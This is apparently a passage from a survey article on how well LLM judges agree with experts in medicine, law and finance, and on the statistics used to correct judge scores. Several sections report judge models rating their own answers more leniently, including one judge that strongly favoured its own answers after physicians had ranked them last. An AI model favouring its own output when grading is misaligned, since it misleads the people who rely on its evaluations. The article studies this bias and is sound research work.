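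ProfBench has a useful way of measuring self-preference. For each of the three answering models, Wang and colleagues take the share of criteria that the judge passes and subtract the share that the experts pass. The bias index is the highest of the three results minus the lowest:

| Judge | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-nano-8B | −28.5 | −26.5 | −30.0 | 3.5 |
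| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

Nemotron-nano-8B grades far too harshly, but it does so for every model, so the gaps between the models would change by only a few points. GPT-4.1-nano's scores are much closer to the experts' for two of the models, but it would still move o3 well down the ranking. OpenAI makes both o3 and GPT-4.1-nano, so this is the reverse of self-preference, and the index still detects it. When o3 was the judge, with little reasoning, it favored its own answers over the other models' by only one or two points.

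A judge's overall score is its macro-F1, the measure OpenAI used for HealthBench's judge, minus its bias index. The best single judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro with 78.2. Wang and colleagues matched that with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, for $0.70 per run instead of $41.46. More reasoning made this judge more accurate in some areas but also made its scores for o3 more lenient, so they used high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and questions of style, and low effort for everything else. This lowered the bias index to 0.5. They seem to have chosen the combination after seeing results on the same answers, which probably inflates its score a little. The index also covers only three models from 2025, so measuring the judge's bias on a later model would require new expert labels.

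### Correlation and agreement

Suppose experts give four memos 4, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and a judge model gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every memo one point higher than the experts do. This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to pick the best memo. But if the pass mark is 7, the judge passes three memos and the experts pass two.

Researchers often choose judges by correlation all the same, as Shi and colleagues did for PLawBench. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use it only as a first filter. They had three people and 54 models mark 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, with the correct answer available. The first step removes any model whose correlation with the average human mark is below 0.80, and 36 models survived it. The second step compares each survivor's average kappa with the human raters'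 own average:

z = (judge's kappa − human average) / spread of the human kappas

A z-score between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and 23 models fell in that range. Another four scored above 1. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" because they agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. Together, the 27 models form the top tier.

The 27 models in the top tier are the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the correlation cutoff from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same models without using kappa. The argument against relying on correlation is still sound. A judge has less room to be systematically harsh when there are only three possible marks and it is given the right answer. The danger is greater on benchmarks like PLawBench, where a judge awards dozens of points.

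The four super-consistent models scored only slightly higher than people. Their kappas were 0.804 to 0.813, while the average between two humans was 0.801. The z-scores make these gaps look larger because they are divided by the spread in agreement between pairs of human raters, which was very small. Han and colleagues discuss whether such models are more reliable than people or are ignoring legitimate differences of opinion, but with a gap of about 0.01 and only three raters, there may be no real difference to explain. The questions were fairly general, on encyclopedia articles, technical support and company documents, so a place in the top tier is weak evidence of how well a model would mark medical or legal advice.

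### Replacing a human rater

Han and colleagues' second step is one way to decide when a judge model can reasonably replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal procedure for making this decision, usually called the alt-test. It needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 answers.

Imagine that physicians A, B and C have each marked 100 answers about painkillers.

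1. Set A aside. For each answer, check whether the judge or A agrees better with B and C. Ties count for both.
2. Suppose the judge does at least as well as A on 85 answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92.
3. Subtract an allowance from A's figure, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A's 0.92 becomes 0.72.
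4. Test whether the judge's 0.85 is significantly higher than 0.72. Here it is, so the judge "wins" against A.
5. Repeat with B and C set aside, correcting for the fact that there are several tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the physicians, it passes.

In this example the judge beat A even though A agreed with the other physicians more often. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge would not have beaten A. The allowance sets how much accuracy to give up for a lower price, and 0.2 is generous for work in which an error could cause a stomach bleed. The largest allowance applies to experts because their time costs the most, which seems odd because mistakes often matter most in their work.

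The alt-test was harder to pass than the older comparisons. None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed it on the expert votes in MT-Bench with a basic prompt. Those models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

One limitation is that the same people have to mark many of the same answers, which specialists rarely have time for. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes three human labels for each answer and measures how well the labels agree beyond chance. It then replaces one label at random with the judge's, measures agreement again, and repeats the process on many random resamples of the answers. The judge passes if researchers can be confident that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the judge must lower agreement by less than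 0.04.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Results depended most on the task. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and replacing one person with the best judge cut it to 0.61. About 100 answers were usually enough. They also checked the test itself on a dataset of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

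Even this version needs three labels for each answer, and nearly all of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed have only two.

### What "as good as a human" means

All of these procedures measure how closely a judge agrees with a group of people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, the best possible judge on the alt-test is one that always predicts the majority vote. If two physicians overlook the word "warfarin" and the third notices it, a judge that agrees with the third scores lower than one that agrees with the other two. These procedures can't detect a mistake that the whole panel makes.

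Passing the test means even less when people barely agree. Omar and colleagues found that a judge giving random labels starts to pass once human agreement drops below 0.1, because there is little agreement left for it to reduce. They recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Even then, a judge can pass by following the larger of two camps. In their simulations, judges that followed the smaller camp rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool, which is a problem if the smaller camp is, for example, the specialists.

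Researchers also disagree about whether judge models that are more consistent than people should pass. Omar and colleagues pass them because they may be picking up what the raters have in common with less noise. An earlier method, the Statistical Turing Test, fails them because it requires agreement to stay about the same when a model replaces a person. Passing them makes sense when each answer needs one verdict and most human disagreement comes from carelessness. When the disagreement is real, as it may be over whether to accept a settlement, a judge that removes it loses information. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test for such cases.

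### Single answers and rankings

A judge model can misgrade many individual answers and still be right about which model is better. In ProfBench, the chosen judge's macro-F1 against the experts was 78.7 out of 100. But when Wang and colleagues added up its marks, each model's total came within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the total from the experts' marks, because wrong passes and wrong fails largely cancelled out.

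A judge can also agree with experts on almost every answer and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and experts pass 72 answers from the first and 70 from the second. The judge agrees with the experts on everything except five bad answers from the second model, which it passes. It has agreed on 195 of 200 answers, or 97.5%, but it puts the second model first, by 75 to 72. The agreement rate doesn't show whether errors fall evenly across models, which is what matters for a ranking. The bias index shows this, at least for the models it includes.

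Some benchmarks report that several judges produce the same ranking. *Magis-Bench* (2026) has 74 questions from Brazilian exams for would-be magistrates, and four judge models ranked 23 models on it almost identically. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when they show no agreement, was 0.984. Any of the four judges would therefore have given nearly the same ranking. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that magistrates would rank the models the same way, because judges that all give higher scores to long or confident answers would also agree with one another. A high W is also easier to reach when the models vary widely in ability, because very weak models are easy to tell from very strong ones.

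A law firm choosing between two leading models can tolerate a fair number of errors on single answers if the judge treats both models alike, because it compares averages over many answers. A hospital that uses a judge to check each reply before a patient sees it can't rely on averages. It needs to know how many dangerous replies the judge would let through, which neither a correlation nor a matching ranking shows.

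## How well judge models match experts in medicine, law, finance and other fields

Most tests of judge models in specialist fields come from medicine, with a few from finance and law. The models tend to agree well with experts on well-defined tasks, such as checking whether a clinical note contains the required information, and less well on open-ended questions. Several studies also give possible reasons for the models' errors, and some report attempts to reduce them.

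### Two reviews of medical judges

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 studies from 2023 to early 2026. Agreement between judge models and experts was 0.82–0.93 on structured documentation, 0.64–0.79 on partly structured tasks and 0.47–0.71 on complex reasoning.

The trend is believable, but the last range, 0.47 to 0.71, mixes two measures. The 0.47 is an intraclass correlation from MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks. It measures how closely raters' scores match, and a judge that guessed would get about 0. The 0.71 is a macro F1 score from HealthBench, where a judge that guessed would get about 0.5 if it passed criteria as often as physicians do. HealthBench's scores run from 0.57 to 0.71, so its lowest is close to guessing even though it is higher than MedHELM's 0.47. On both benchmarks, judges agreed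 with experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

Li and colleagues, a different team, reviewed 134 studies. They describe agreement as often moderate to strong in the studies that measured it, with large differences between tasks.

Many studies did little to check their judges. Of the 49 in the smaller review, 13 involved no human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts. Only 13 studies tested for any kind of bias, and only two tested for self-preference, although 27 took all their judges from the GPT family.

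Li, Akhtar and colleagues consider this combination dangerous. A judge that shares training data with the model it marks will probably share its gaps in knowledge, and they argue that agreement statistics can't distinguish an accurate verdict from shared ignorance. That is true when the agreement is between two models, but comparing the judge's verdicts with a physician's can still expose the error if the physician knows what both models missed. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the 13 studies without experts.

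### Questions from practising physicians

US physicians send more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 of these questions from one week in June 2026. One was how soon after delivery a patient with prediabetes should have her blood sugar rechecked. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered the questions.

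Physicians from the matching specialty then compared two unlabelled answers to the same question on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. In total, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The three general-purpose models also judged the same pairs.

The physicians put OpenEvidence first on all five qualities. Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed about the best system but ranked the others differently. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the judge and the physicians put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

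| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

The last column is calculated from the tau values, assuming no ties. Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs across the five qualities. A judge that ranked OpenEvidence first on every quality would get at least 15 pairs right, however it ranked the other three systems. GPT-5.5 and the panel got fewer than 15, so neither can have ranked OpenEvidence first on all five.

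With so few systems, tau is a crude measure. Swapping two neighbouring systems in one ranking changes it by a third, and the physicians rated some neighbours almost equally. On accuracy, Claude's losses exceeded its wins by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini's by 2.1, a difference well within the margin of error. A judge that reversed those two may not have been wrong, but one that ranked GPT-5.5 highly was, because GPT-5.5 was clearly last on accuracy, at −21.

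The study has other weaknesses. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers work for it and the statistician didn't know which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians invited completed the survey. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning, so they might do better with more.

### Short answers in German

Judges came closer to physicians on a much narrower task. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use for revision. The missing part is usually a word or a short term. Five models answered each question, and physicians marked every answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of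 the questions. For each of the rest, two physicians marked the answers and another helped to settle disagreements. Nine judge models then did the same job under the same criteria. Both physicians and judges saw a sample answer.

The best judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, and the other eight models ranged from 0.33 to 0.62. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the majority verdict of the other nine.

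The judge had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of physicians, while two individual physicians had an average kappa of 0.612 with each other. Comparing these figures would unfairly favor the judge, because individual mistakes cancel out in a majority, which makes it easier to agree with than a single person. Philipp and colleagues therefore compare each physician with a majority too.

A judge that can do this is useful for marking exams. Recognising that "insulin" correctly fills a gap is much easier than deciding whether a treatment plan suits a patient, so this result doesn't contradict the weaker results on open questions.

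### The same answers under a different judge

A judge model can match physicians and still change a benchmark's scores greatly. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained open medical models and used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, to score them on HealthBench. They checked Gemma against the physicians' verdicts that OpenAI had collected on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, and the physicians' was 0.672.

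They also had Gemma score gpt-oss-120b, a model for which OpenAI had published results using the original judge, GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Full benchmark | Hard questions | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma's score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on the general criteria.

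The last column helps explain how this could happen. The physicians' verdicts cover only the 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, and Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on those. Most of HealthBench's criteria each apply to only one conversation, and Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on those. The full score depends mostly on these conversation-specific criteria, but the check against physicians did not cover them.

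Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues generated new answers from gpt-oss-120b, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. But they point out that their score for the model at low reasoning effort is higher than the 57.6 OpenAI reported for it at high effort. The comparison between Gemma and Qwen is cleaner because both judged the same answers. Qwen scored them 9.4 points higher than Gemma did on the full benchmark and 15.8 points higher on the hard questions.

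Switching the judge from Gemma to Qwen could produce an apparent gain nearly as large as the one from the team's medical training, which raised Apertus-70B, one of their base models, by about 10 points under a single judge. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct for this, because the gap between the two judges changes size and even direction with the kind of criterion. Models can be compared safely only when the same judge has scored them.

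The choice of cases also affects how closely a judge appears to agree with experts. In a second test, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared judges with clinicians who had chosen between two answers to a difficult case. On the 576 pairs where all the clinicians agreed, Gemma's kappa was about 0.60. On all 1,325 pairs, including disputed ones, it was 0.36, though single clinicians did slightly worse, at 0.31. A study that reports only the unanimous cases shows how well the judge handles clear questions, which may be a minority of those it will be given.

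GPT-5.6 Sol, by far the best-known model in that test, agreed with clinicians less than any other judge did, with a kappa of 0.40 on the unanimous pairs. All the judges ran without reasoning. A lab that picks its judge by reputation could easily end up with one that is worse than a small open model.

### Finance: judges that don't know the answer

The clearest evidence about missing knowledge comes from finance. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check.

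In one accounting question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 in each of the following two Marches. The task is to work out what goes into her accounts for 2023. The total of $21,000 is spread evenly over the lease, which makes $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. She has paid only $3,000, so she also has to record the $4,875 she owes. A judge that doesn't know this rule might well accept an answer that records just the $3,000.

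Six models gave a total of 1,200 answers to these questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three people marked each answer, and on BFF-Bench they were the professionals who had written the questions. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the answers under three conditions: without a reference answer, with one they had written themselves, and with one written by a person.

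The kappa values below are for judges that marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, its verdicts were only slightly better than chance unless it was shown a correct answer. Having it write its own reference answer first didn't help, because it then graded other answers against its own wrong one. MT-Bench led to advice that judges should work out a solution first, since this made GPT-4 much better at judging maths, but the method depends on the solution being right. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with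 those MT-Bench questions were wrong or contradicted themselves.

A verified model answer can also serve as the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges averaged a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with the human reference. Using a model's answer is a reasonable way to save work, since checking an answer takes less work than writing one, but Krumdick and colleagues warn that it may increase self-preference.

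The judges tested here are old, and current models could answer many more of the questions. But developers keep writing harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart, and a judge without a reference is least reliable on the questions those models fail. Scores on a benchmark as hard as GDPx would mean very little if the judge had to rely on its own knowledge.

### Wording and substance

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges given a reference answer simply reward answers that resemble it. They had people edit the references to keep their style but reach a wrong conclusion. Average kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.21 with the edited references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an unrelated reference from another question. The judges were therefore using the content of the reference. Some judges in AgentJudgeBench, by contrast, gave tool plans much the same marks whether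 the reference was right or wrong.

The judge models did not always check answers carefully against the reference answer, and some passed answers that they wrongly described as agreeing with it. In a few cases, a judge detected an error in the reference and correctly overruled it.

The researchers also tested older methods that pick whichever of two answers shares more words with the reference. Even the weakest judge model did better than all of these methods with a human reference, but without one, some judges did no better than counting shared words, despite costing far more to run.

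Judges can also reward length in place of substance. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained models that write longer answers than their base models, which helps them score higher on a rubric. The researchers applied a version of OpenAI's length correction that also adds points to answers under 2,000 characters. With this correction, Apertus-70B's gain from medical training fell from 10 points to 4.6, and another of their models went from leading Google's MedGemma by 1.4 points to trailing it by 2.2.

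Correcting judges for length may go too far, because physicians like longer answers too. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 lost on accuracy by 23 points when its answer was the shorter one and came out about even when its answer was longer. A judge that ignored length completely might therefore agree with physicians less often than one that shares their preference.

### Law

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership take a multiple-choice test on the law and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the 2025 exam, with software that searched statutes and past rulings for the models. The official examining committee marked the models' work.

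GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the multiple-choice test and Bielik scored 70%. Claude scored 40%, mainly because its system had answered only 30 of the 50 questions when time ran out. None of the three passed the written part.

GPT-4o also graded the written judgments, and its assessments often differed from the committee's. It used eight criteria that the researchers had taken from the committee's documents. Out of 100 points, 30 were for applying the right legal provisions, 30 for connecting the facts to the conclusion, 20 for the structure of the judgment, and 20 for the wording of the ruling, language and style.

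Official criteria were evidently not enough. One criterion is whether the judgment relies on laws that exist and apply to the case. Incorrect citations were among the main weaknesses Karp and colleagues found in the models' work, and an examiner needs to know Polish procurement law to spot them. The criteria in ProfBench and PLawBench are easier for a judge model to apply because experts wrote them for each task and put much of the necessary knowledge into the rubric.

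The title of Karp and colleagues' paper claims more than the study can establish with three models and one exam case. The study is still valuable because a real committee gave the human marks by its usual standards, which few studies of judge models can offer. Its results also fit the pattern in medicine. On 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about formal requirements, such as whether someone had notified the public body of the appeal. Answering these questions means extracting facts from a case description, which is a structured task, unlike writing or marking a judgment.

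Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, tried to make marking more structured by splitting a long answer into "Legal Data Points", each containing one piece of information, and having a judge model assess each point for correctness and relevance. Suppose an answer says that a tenant may leave on three months' notice and will lose the deposit. A judge model that assesses the whole answer at once might approve it because the notice period is right, whereas one that assesses each statement separately also has to check the claim about the deposit.

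The method's scores correlated better with lawyers' assessments than those of the other methods tested, both on private data and on part of LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. The method also helped the lawyers agree with one another about what was correct.

The method in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* splits a legal answer into data points and has a judge model check each one without a reference answer. This saves money but leaves the judge dependent on its own knowledge. If the judge is wrong about deposits, for example, splitting the answer won't correct the error. A warning that the answer leaves out also produces no data point, so the judge has nothing to check. *LeMAJ* lists detecting incorrect and missing information as an area for improvement.

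### Dietetics and mental health

In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of professionals and found that the two agreed 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Krumdick and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement and note that the dataset had only 25 questions. That is too few to show that one field is harder to judge than the other, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. At the time, it was a useful warning that the "over 80%" agreement from MT-Bench wouldn't carry over to expert work.

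### Self-preference

GPT-5.5 ranked low in Feng and colleagues' study largely because of how it rated its own answers. The physicians ranked those answers last on all five qualities, but GPT-5.5 as a judge strongly favoured them, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Removing names from the answers and randomising their order, both common precautions, didn't prevent this bias. A preference for longer answers can't explain it, since GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

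Philipp and colleagues measured self-preference on the German flashcards by comparing a model's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of judges from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five models graded their own answers more leniently than the other judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B graded its own more harshly, by about 4. Judges also graded another model from their own family more leniently in five of six cases, by 4 to 12 points.

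Some of the 16 points could be ordinary leniency, since a judge that passes too many answers from every model will also pass too many of its own. ProfBench's bias index separates leniency from favouritism, but the comparison with other judges doesn't. If all 16 points were favouritism, they would matter a great deal, because the best two models on the flashcards were only 9 points apart.

Krumdick and colleagues used experts' verdicts to count how often judge models passed wrong answers. On average, judges passed their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or had written the reference itself, and a human-written reference reduced it.

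This suggests that self-preference comes partly from missing knowledge. A model that answers in the test that Abigail should record only $3,000 will also approve that answer when it acts as a judge, whichever model wrote it. This can happen without the model recognising its own writing or favouring its own style. If so, giving the judge a correct reference answer addresses both problems, and hiding the author's name doesn't help. Using a judge from another model family should also help, but only where the two families make different mistakes.

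### Overconfidence

The physicians in the German study could abstain when they weren't qualified to judge an answer, and they abstained more often on harder questions. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judge models abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The two weakest judges abstained most, on 4% and 6% of answers, but hardly more on difficult questions than on easy ones.

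Gemini 3 Flash never abstained as a judge, and its judgments were usually right. But a hospital might want a judge model to pass doubtful cases to a physician, and if the model never marks any case as uncertain, the hospital has no way to select them.

Feng and colleagues found that the judges were overconfident in another way, reporting bigger gaps between the systems than the physicians did. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the judges to call a tie only when two answers were indistinguishable. The physicians rated about 45% of the pairs as equal when they compared Claude with Gemini on accuracy. Dozens of physicians with different opinions will also produce smaller average gaps than one model that applies the same preference every time.

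One remedy is to show a judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if its verdict changes, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did. With Gemma as the judge, this raised the number of ties from 16 or fewer to 61 out of 576. But its agreement with clinicians fell from 78–79% to 76%, so a good number of the withdrawn verdicts had been correct. That is a slight loss for ranking models, but a hospital that wants to know which verdicts a person should review could find the 61 flagged cases more useful than two or three points of agreement.

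### Panels of judges

The standard way to correct for a single judge model's faults is to combine the verdicts of several. In three of these studies, this improved agreement with experts little or not at all.

| Study | Best single judge | Panel | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | 0.694 | 0.695 | Kappa |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | 0.583 | 0.564 | Kappa |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.467 | −0.067 | Kendall's tau |

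Even the tiny gain in the first row is overstated, because Philipp and colleagues tried every panel of three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven and reported the best one, choosing and scoring it on the same 200 questions. The margin of error on the difference was nearly ±0.06.

Voting removes errors that judges make independently, as it did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. But judge models are trained on much of the same text and probably share many mistakes, which voting doesn't remove. A panel also counts the votes of weak or biased members. The panel in Feng and colleagues' study had a lower tau than the average of the three single judges, about 0.18.

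Panels are still useful for showing when a result depends on the choice of judge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared one of their medical models, built on EuroLLM-9B, with the original. Counting ties as half a win, the medical model won 71% of comparisons when Muse-Glimmer-30B was the judge, 51% with Gemma and 34% with Qwen3.8-27B. The two models were level on the panel's majority vote. That is a sensible summary, but the separate figures are more informative, because a team using only one of these judges could have reported a clear improvement or a clear failure from the same answers.

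## Correcting scores for the judge's mistakes

If a benchmark's publisher knows how often the judge errs, it can use the judge's score to estimate the score that experts would have given. This requires a calibration set, a group of answers that both the experts and the judge have marked. The standard correction comes from epidemiologists, who have long had the same problem with screening tests that miss some patients and wrongly flag others.

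Correcting for the judge's mistakes can make a model's average score more accurate, but it doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

### How far off a raw score is

Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and q₀ its specificity (the share of incorrect answers it fails). The judge can pass an answer because it is correct and the judge recognises this, or because it is incorrect and the judge misses the error. The raw score, p, adds the two together:

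p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a model is 60% accurate, this judge correctly passes 54% of the model's answers and wrongly passes another 12%, so the model scores 66%.

| True accuracy | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 66% |
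| 70% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The 10-point gap between the models at 60% and 70% shrinks to 6 points. Collot and colleagues describe this effect, in which the judge multiplies every gap by Youden's J, here 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true score of 75%, but the judge scores weaker models too high and stronger ones too low. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score therefore wouldn't help.

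### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from the results of a screening test. It solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the model that scored 66%, this gives 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%, which is right.

In practice nobody knows q₀ and q₁ exactly. Experts mark some answers, and the judge's error rates on those answers serve as estimates. The variance of the corrected score includes this uncertainty:

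Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of test answers that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. The first term comes from chance in which questions are in the test. The second and third come from not knowing the judge's specificity and sensitivity exactly. Dividing by J² magnifies all three when the judge is poor.

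With 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the corrected score for the model that is 60% accurate has a 95% margin of error of about 9.7 points. The raw score's margin is only 2.9 points, but its range of about 63% to 69% excludes the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with this judge and these sample sizes, the raw score's 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

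Even if the judge marked an unlimited number of answers, the margin would fall only from 9.7 to 8.4 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels.

### Dividing the expert labels

Lee and colleagues narrow the margin by choosing how many correct and incorrect answers go into the calibration set. If a model is 90% accurate, the judge's sensitivity affects nearly all of its answers and the specificity affects few of them, so it makes sense to spend more labels on measuring sensitivity. Their procedure has three steps:

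1. Start with a small pilot set, for example 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers, to get rough values for q₀ and q₁.
2. Divide the judge's error rate on incorrect answers by its error rate on correct ones. For the judge above, this ratio r is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.
3. Divide the total number of labels so that m₀/m₁ is about (1/p − 1)√r.

For the 60% accurate model, the rule divides 200 labels almost equally between incorrect and correct answers, and the margin stays at 9.7 points. For the 90% accurate model, it assigns about 50 labels to incorrect answers and 150 to correct ones, which cuts the margin from 9.7 to 8.4 points.

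Nobody knows an answer is incorrect until an expert has marked it. To find 50 incorrect answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, experts would have to mark about 500 of its answers. Those 500 marks would measure the model's accuracy to within 2.6 percentage points without any judge. The procedure is therefore most useful to a team that already has marked answers, perhaps from earlier models.

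Even without this difficulty, it may be better to ignore the judge. If experts marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the model that is 60% accurate, the margin of error would be 6.8 points, compared with 9.7 for the corrected judge score. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can mark unlimited answers, both must be at least 0.86 for the corrected score to do better on a model that is 60% accurate, and at least 0.93 on one that is 90% accurate.

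They also tried seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models' answers. None of the judges was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Specialist work is probably closer to Chatbot Arena, because judges often disagree with experts on open-ended questions.

### Prediction-powered inference

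A different method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the experts' verdicts and uses the judge to improve them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, present the version that most of the later papers recommend. For a benchmark score, it is:

estimate = experts' average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the test answers − judge's average on the calibration set)

Suppose physicians mark 200 randomly chosen answers from a model and pass 58% of them. The judge passes 64% of the same 200, and 66% of another 1,000 that no physician has seen. The physicians' sample was therefore probably slightly worse than the model's usual answers, so 58% is probably a little low.

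The weight λ determines how much of the judge's 2-point difference to add. At 0 the method ignores the judge, and at 1 it is the original form of prediction-powered inference, PPI. The best value for pass-or-fail verdicts depends on how good the judge is and how many answers it has marked (m is the size of the calibration set):

λ = [n / (n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

Here λ is about 0.54, so the estimate is 58 + 0.54 × 2, or about 59%. If the judge were useless, J and λ would both be 0, and the estimate would stay at the physicians' 58%. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so it would be undefined for the same judge.

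Here are the margins of error for a model that is 60% accurate, with the same judge and 1,000 test answers:

| Method | Expert labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | None | 2.9 points, around the wrong value |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 correct, 100 incorrect | 9.7 points |
| Experts only | 200 at random | 6.8 points |
| PPI | 200 at random | 6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 200 at random | 5.6 points |

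*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no other standard method beats PPI++ when it uses the best weight.

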